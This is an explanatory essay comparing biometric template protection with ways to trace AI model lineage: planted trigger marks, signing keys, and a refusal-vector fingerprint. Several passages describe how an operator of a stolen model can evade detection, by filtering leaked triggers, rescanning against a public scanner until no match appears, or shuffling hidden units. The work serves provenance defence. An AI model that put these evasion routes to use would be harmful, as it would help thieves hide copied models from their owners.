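Early tests of BioHashing reported no errors at all. The testers had given every person a different key, so an impostor failed for lack of the right key, whatever their finger looked like. A fairer test assumes that the impostor has stolen the key. Under that assumption, Rathgeb and Uhl report, the error rate of one fingerprint system with 180-bit records rose from 0% to 5.31%. (This is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often.)

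### Hiding a secret behind a noisy template

Juels and Wattenberg found a way to use a hash despite the noise. Their method, fuzzy commitment, draws a random secret and encodes it with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a few errors do no harm. A small example has 3 secret bits and a 15-bit template:

1. Draw 3 secret bits, here 0, 1 and 1, and repeat each one five times to make a 15-bit codeword.
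2. Compare the codeword with the template bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the offset.
3. Store the offset and the hash of the codeword, and delete the template.
4. At login, combine the new reading with the offset in the same way, and take the majority in each block of five.
5. Hash the corrected codeword and compare it with the stored hash.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
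|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 01010 | 10101 | 11001 |
| Codeword | 00000 | 11111 | 11111 |
| Stored offset | 01010 | 01010 | 00110 |
| New reading | 11010 | 11101 | 10011 |
| New reading combined with the offset | 10000 | 10111 | 10101 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The new reading has one wrong bit in each of the first two blocks and two in the third, but the system still recovers 0, 1, 1. Three wrong bits in one block would flip the majority, and the login would fail.

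The offset also reveals part of the template to a thief. Each block of the codeword is either all zeros or all ones, so if the offset's first block is 01010, the template's first block is either 01010 or 10101. That leaves 2 possibilities out of 32, which reveals 4 of the block's 5 bits. Over the whole template, the offset can reveal 12 of the 15 bits. The other three depend on the secret, and in this example a thief could hash all eight possible codewords, find the one that matches, and recover the entire template.

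Longer secrets prevent that search. Juels and Wattenberg recommend about 80 secret bits, which a thief would need around 2^79 hash calculations to find. But for a template of fixed length, a longer secret leaves less room for correcting errors. With a 15-bit template and the same repetition method, the options are:

| Repeats of each secret bit | Secret bits | Wrong bits tolerated per block | Template bits the offset can give away |
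|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 of 5 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 7 of 15 | 14 |

Better codes improve this tradeoff but don't remove it. For a fingerprint template of about 540 bits, Juels and Wattenberg chose a code with 511-bit codewords and 76 secret bits that corrects up to 85 wrong bits, almost 17%. By the same calculation, its offset can reveal 435 bits of the template. The remaining 76 protect the person fully only if the template's bits are random, and real fingerprints have patterns that would help a thief guess them. In *Fuzzy Extractors*, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) judged the construction nearly optimal for this kind of noise, so another design would not reduce the leak by much.

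To reissue a record, the system only has to draw a new secret. Suppose the new secret is 1, 1, 0, which gives the offset 10101 01010 11001. A thief who has both records can combine the two offsets to get 11111 00000 11111. The template cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two codewords, in which every block is uniform. Two unrelated templates would produce such a pattern by chance only once in 4,096 times, so the thief can infer that the two records very likely share a template. The record is therefore renewable but linkable. Shuffling the template's bits differently before each commitment would disturb the pattern, but the operator might then have to keep the shuffles secret too.

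### Measured costs in accuracy and security

Rathgeb and Uhl collected published results for fuzzy commitment. The systems used different data, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Trait | Genuine users wrongly rejected | Impostors wrongly accepted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.47% | 0% | Ideal images, 140-bit key |
| Iris | 5.62% | 0% | Less ideal images, 40-bit key |
| Face | 3.5% | 0% | Several images at enrolment |
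| Fingerprint | 12.6% | 0% | |
| Face | about 30% | 0% | Short key |

The zeros in the third column are weak evidence of security. A thief can try other people's irises until one passes instead of guessing the key, so the false accept rate limits the security however long the key is. Security in bits is usually estimated as −log₂ of that rate. In an example from Rathgeb and colleagues, a system that wrongly accepts 0.01% of impostors has only about 13 bits. The test behind the first row used 700 images from 70 people, who form 2,415 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, finding no errors among them would support only a rate of about 1 in 800, or less than 10 bits of security, although the key is 140 bits long.

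A false match can also expose the template. Rathgeb and colleagues describe how a thief with a reading that passes could change its bits one at a time until it just fails, then flip each bit in turn. If a flip makes the reading pass again, the new value matches the template, and otherwise the old value was correct. Testing every bit this way recovers the whole template.

Recognition has become more accurate since 2011, which also improves security. Rathgeb and colleagues report false accept rates well below 0.1% for recent face systems and above 10% for comparable older ones. *Privacy-preserving Multi-biometric Indexing based on Frequent Binary Patterns* (2023) lists a later cancelable face system that wrongly rejected 0.1% of users and wrongly accepted 0.022% of impostors, which is equivalent to about 12 bits of security. Combining traits also helps. In results that Rathgeb and Uhl cite,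 a system using both iris and fingerprint wrongly rejected 1.8% of users at a false accept rate of about 0.01%, while the same method rejected 12% with the iris alone and 21.2% with the fingerprint alone.

Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than unlinkability. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021) found that the designers of most of the methods it reviewed had argued for renewability and unlinkability without measuring them. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure unlinkability and applies it to four protection techniques.

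### Triggers that an operator has seen

A developer can replace a trigger planted in a model, much as a person can change a password but not a fingerprint. But each test reveals the trigger to the operator, so Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, every trigger becomes public after one use. Even if a trigger looks natural, the operator can block that exact sentence and lose almost no customers, because hardly anyone else would send those particular 16 tokens.

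This is one reason they put 24,576 marks in a single model. That is enough for more than 2,400 tests at ten triggers each, or 245 tests at 100 each. When the developer plants more marks, fine-tuning erases a larger share of them, but the number that survive still rises.

Copies made for individual customers use up triggers faster. In the scheme that resists cooperating customers, the developer tries every mark in the set, 2,048 in the main example, and scores each customer's copy by the replies, so one investigation could expose the whole set. Each copy carries only about 500 of those marks, so a model with room for 24,576 could in principle hold marks from about 49 sets, which would require generating about 100,000 different marks. Nasery and colleagues did not test this, and they leave for future work attacks that combine fine-tuning with cooperation between customers.

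Spare triggers replace those a developer has used, but they don't help if someone steals the full list. A careful developer would therefore store the list in batches under separate keys and open only one batch per dispute. Chain & Hash needs this separation even more because each proof uses up a whole set of questions, so a developer who wants to bring several cases has to plant several independent sets before release.

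### Copies that are already in circulation

Suppose Alder's developer releases version 1.0 in January, and the list of triggers leaks in June. The developer can plant new marks and release version 1.1 in July, but the new marks protect only version 1.1 and models built from it. Version 1.0 is on thousands of computers, and the developer can't recall it. Alder-Law and Alder-Code, which were built from version 1.0, still carry the leaked marks, and so will every model that descends from them.

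The leaked marks will still be useful for a while, because an operator has to learn about them and filter them out, and many won't bother. So the developer should keep trying them, but a failed test would no longer be much evidence that a model isn't descended from version 1.0.

A company that keeps its weights private can replace a leaked identity more easily, because it can change the marks on every copy it controls. It could also change them on a schedule, such as every month, so that the marks in a leaked copy would show the month in which it was stolen.

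Changing the key of an output watermark raises a similar problem, because a student model trained on text written before the change learned the old key's signal. The developer therefore has to keep every old key and test a suspect model against the key that was in use when its maker could have collected the text.

### A stolen signing key

A thief with Alder's private signing key can sign a tampered version of Alder, and the file will pass users' signature check. The developer can announce that the old key is no longer valid, create a new one, and sign the same files again. The signature is separate from the weights, so even someone who downloaded Alder a year ago can fetch the new signature and check their copy against it. A mark embedded in the weights can't be replaced this way in copies already released.

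Changing the key doesn't affect the record of descent either. A signed statement for Alder-Law names its parent by the hash of Alder's files, and that hash stays the same whoever signs them. If the law firm loses its own key, it has to sign its statement again, but nothing changes for Alder.

Old signatures are harder to deal with. Suppose the developer signs Alder in March, a thief copies the key on 10 June, and the developer finds out on 1 July. The thief can write any date on a forged signature, including one in March. Without an independent record of when each signature was made, users can't separate the genuine ones from the forgeries, and the developer has to withdraw them all. A public log solves this by recording when each signature arrived. Users can accept entries from before 10 June and reject later ones. If the developer isn't sure when the theft happened, it can choose an earlier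 cut-off and sign the affected files again.

Short-lived certificates limit what a thief can gain by stealing a key. With Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, a signature counts only if the developer made it before the certificate expired, so a thief who copies the temporary key an hour later can't use it. The thief would instead have to take over the developer's login account, and could then obtain new certificates in the developer's name.

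The developer can spot such forgeries in the public log only after they happen. If it checks the log once a day, people may download and trust a forged model for up to a day before anyone warns them. Users also have to learn that a key or account is no longer trustworthy, and a computer that checks signatures offline may keep accepting signatures from it.

### Recording an intrinsic trait in a different way

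A developer can't replace an intrinsic fingerprint, but often only the test for it leaks. If an operator has trained a model to evade a known set of questions, new ones may still expose it, as TrFP's private prompts did. This doesn't help methods that read only the weights, because they don't use prompts.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, a paper from February 2026, come closest to a protected template for models. They use the way a model reacts to requests it has learned to refuse:

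1. Collect harmful prompts, which a safety-trained model should refuse, and harmless ones.
2. At each layer, record the activations for the last token of each prompt, and average them separately for the two groups.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1. If the averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the result is (0.6, 0.8).
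4. Average these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers, and scale again to get the fingerprint, called the refusal vector.

The fingerprint is a vector with one number per hidden unit, and two fingerprints are compared by cosine similarity. Xu and Sheng used about 10,000 prompts, though 500 gave almost the same vector. Because of this stability, the method takes little compute, but changing the prompts wouldn't produce a new fingerprint. An operator who shifted the refusal vector for one set of harmful prompts would probably shift it for any other.

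The researchers measured four common kinds of change on derivatives of seven base models, from 2 billion to 70 billion weights:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantised model and its base | 0.966 to 0.993 |
| Base model with an adapter, and the base | 0.795 to 0.961 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.681 to 0.934 |
| Merged model and its base | 0.669 to 0.785 |
| Two models with their refusals removed | 0.475 and 0.502 |
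| Independently trained models, 28 pairs | −0.018 to 0.031 |

Xu and Sheng then matched each of 76 derivatives of six base models to the base it resembled most, and every match was correct. The task was made easier by the true base always being among the six candidates, and HuRef and REEF also made no mistakes on a set of 48. Xu and Sheng suggest a threshold of 0.2 for rejecting unrelated models. No unrelated pair came near it, but with only 28 pairs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 11%, even if the pairs were independent.

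The 76 models also didn't include the hardest changes. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other descendants of the same model. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model scored 0.53 to 0.63 against four of them. Xu and Sheng say the distilled model scored low because distillation doesn't preserve the original weights, but this model started from Llama's weights, so long training on R1's replies is a more likely cause.

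The paper presents the drop to about 0.5 in models without refusals as useful because it could reveal tampering with a model's safety training, but the evidence for this is thin. The distilled model's scores are nearly as low, although its makers weren't trying to remove refusals. The two tampered models were also built on Llama 3, while the listed base models include Llama 3.1 but not Llama 3, so the difference between the two generations may explain part of the drop.

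Someone disguising a copied model could defeat the comparison more easily by shuffling its hidden units, which the experiments didn't test. The refusal vector has one entry per hidden unit, so shuffling would make the copy's vector look unrelated to the original's. An investigator would first have to match the units, as AWM does.

### A hash and a proof for the refusal vector

Xu and Sheng also propose publishing the fingerprint in a form that doesn't reveal the weights. They compress it into 512 bits with SimHash, which takes the vector's dot product with random directions and keeps only the signs. This is nearly the same calculation as BioHashing. The hashes of two vectors at an angle θ differ in a fraction θ/π of their bits on average, and the similarity score is 1 minus twice the fraction that differ. Hashes of unrelated vectors differ in about half their bits, for a score of about 0.

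Compression to a hash loses some of the weaker matches. A cosine similarity of 0.30, typical for the pruned model, corresponds to 40% of the bits disagreeing and a score of about 0.19. With 512 bits, the scores of unrelated pairs vary by about 0.04 by chance, so 0.19 would be well above chance. But every published score between the unrelated models is a multiple of 1/64, as a 128-bit hash would produce, and chance variation is twice as large with 128 bits. The pruned model scored between 0.08 and 0.16 against its relatives, and some unrelated pairs scored up to 0.125. On these figures, the hash can't identify a pruned descendant.

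In theory, the hash would allow a fuzzy commitment. A code like the one Juels and Wattenberg chose, which tolerates errors in 17% of the bits, would accept any model with a SimHash score above 0.67. Based on the published scores for the seven base models, it would accept the quantised versions of all seven, the adapter versions of six, the fine-tuned versions of five and the merged versions of none. The commitment would hide the fingerprint but miss merged models, which are a common kind of descendant.

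A hash alone doesn't prove much, because anyone who knows the random directions can calculate a vector with whatever signs they like. The proposal therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. A setup step converts the whole calculation, from the weights to the hash, into a form the proof system can handle, and produces a proving key and a public checking key. The owner uses the proving key and the private weights to create a short proof, and anyone can use the checking key to check that the hash came from those weights.

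Xu and Sheng didn't build this proof, and they acknowledge that proofs for models with billions of weights are an engineering challenge. They expect theirs to be simpler than the proofs proposed for HuRef, which would have to cover how HuRef generates its images. That is doubtful, because HuRef starts directly from the weights, while computing a refusal vector requires running the model on hundreds of prompts, and the proof would have to cover every step. Even a working proof would show only that the hash came from some set of weights. To connect the hash with a particular model, the owner would also have to commit to the weights, and an auditor would need a way to check that a service runs them.

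An operator of such a registry could replace the random directions after a leak, as BioHashing replaces its key, although the proposal doesn't suggest this. Every registered developer would then have to compute a new hash and a new proof, because hashes are comparable only if they use the same directions. Giving each developer its own secret directions would make the records unlinkable, which would defeat the registry's purpose of finding links between models.

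### Where models differ from people

People logging in want the system to recognise them, so they place their finger carefully, carry their key and enrol again after a leak. Revoking the leaked biometric record stops a thief from passing as its owner. But the operator of Cedar, the thief's copy of Alder, wants to avoid recognition, and revoking Alder's fingerprint would only help Cedar go unrecognised. A developer therefore has to keep old triggers, watermark keys and fingerprints in use for as long as old copies circulate.

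Noise is also harder to plan for in model fingerprints than in iris scans. Rathgeb and Uhl report that two images of the same iris differ on average in 20% to 30% of their bits, and designers can measure that figure and choose an error-correcting code to match it. Nobody can measure in advance how far a disguiser will change a model, because the only limit is how much quality the disguiser is willing to lose.

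A thief can recover a biometric template bit by bit by learning after each try whether the reading passed. A public lineage scanner gives the same kind of feedback to the operator of a stolen model, who can alter the model and rescan it until the scanner no longer reports a match. Some of the tests can be kept private and used only in disputes, so the operator gets no feedback from them while altering the model.

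Keeping a template secret helps only if a thief can't measure the trait directly. Once a developer publishes Alder's weights, anyone can compute its refusal vector, its singular values or any other fingerprint, so a protected record would hide nothing. Protected records suit companies that keep their weights private, because a company could register a fingerprint without revealing the model. An investigator who found a leaked copy could then compare it with the record.

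Open weights have one advantage over fingers, because a person has to return before a system can record their finger in a new way. If operators learn to defeat one fingerprinting method, an investigator can apply another to Alder's published weights and the suspect's without help from either developer, even if both models came out years before the method existed.
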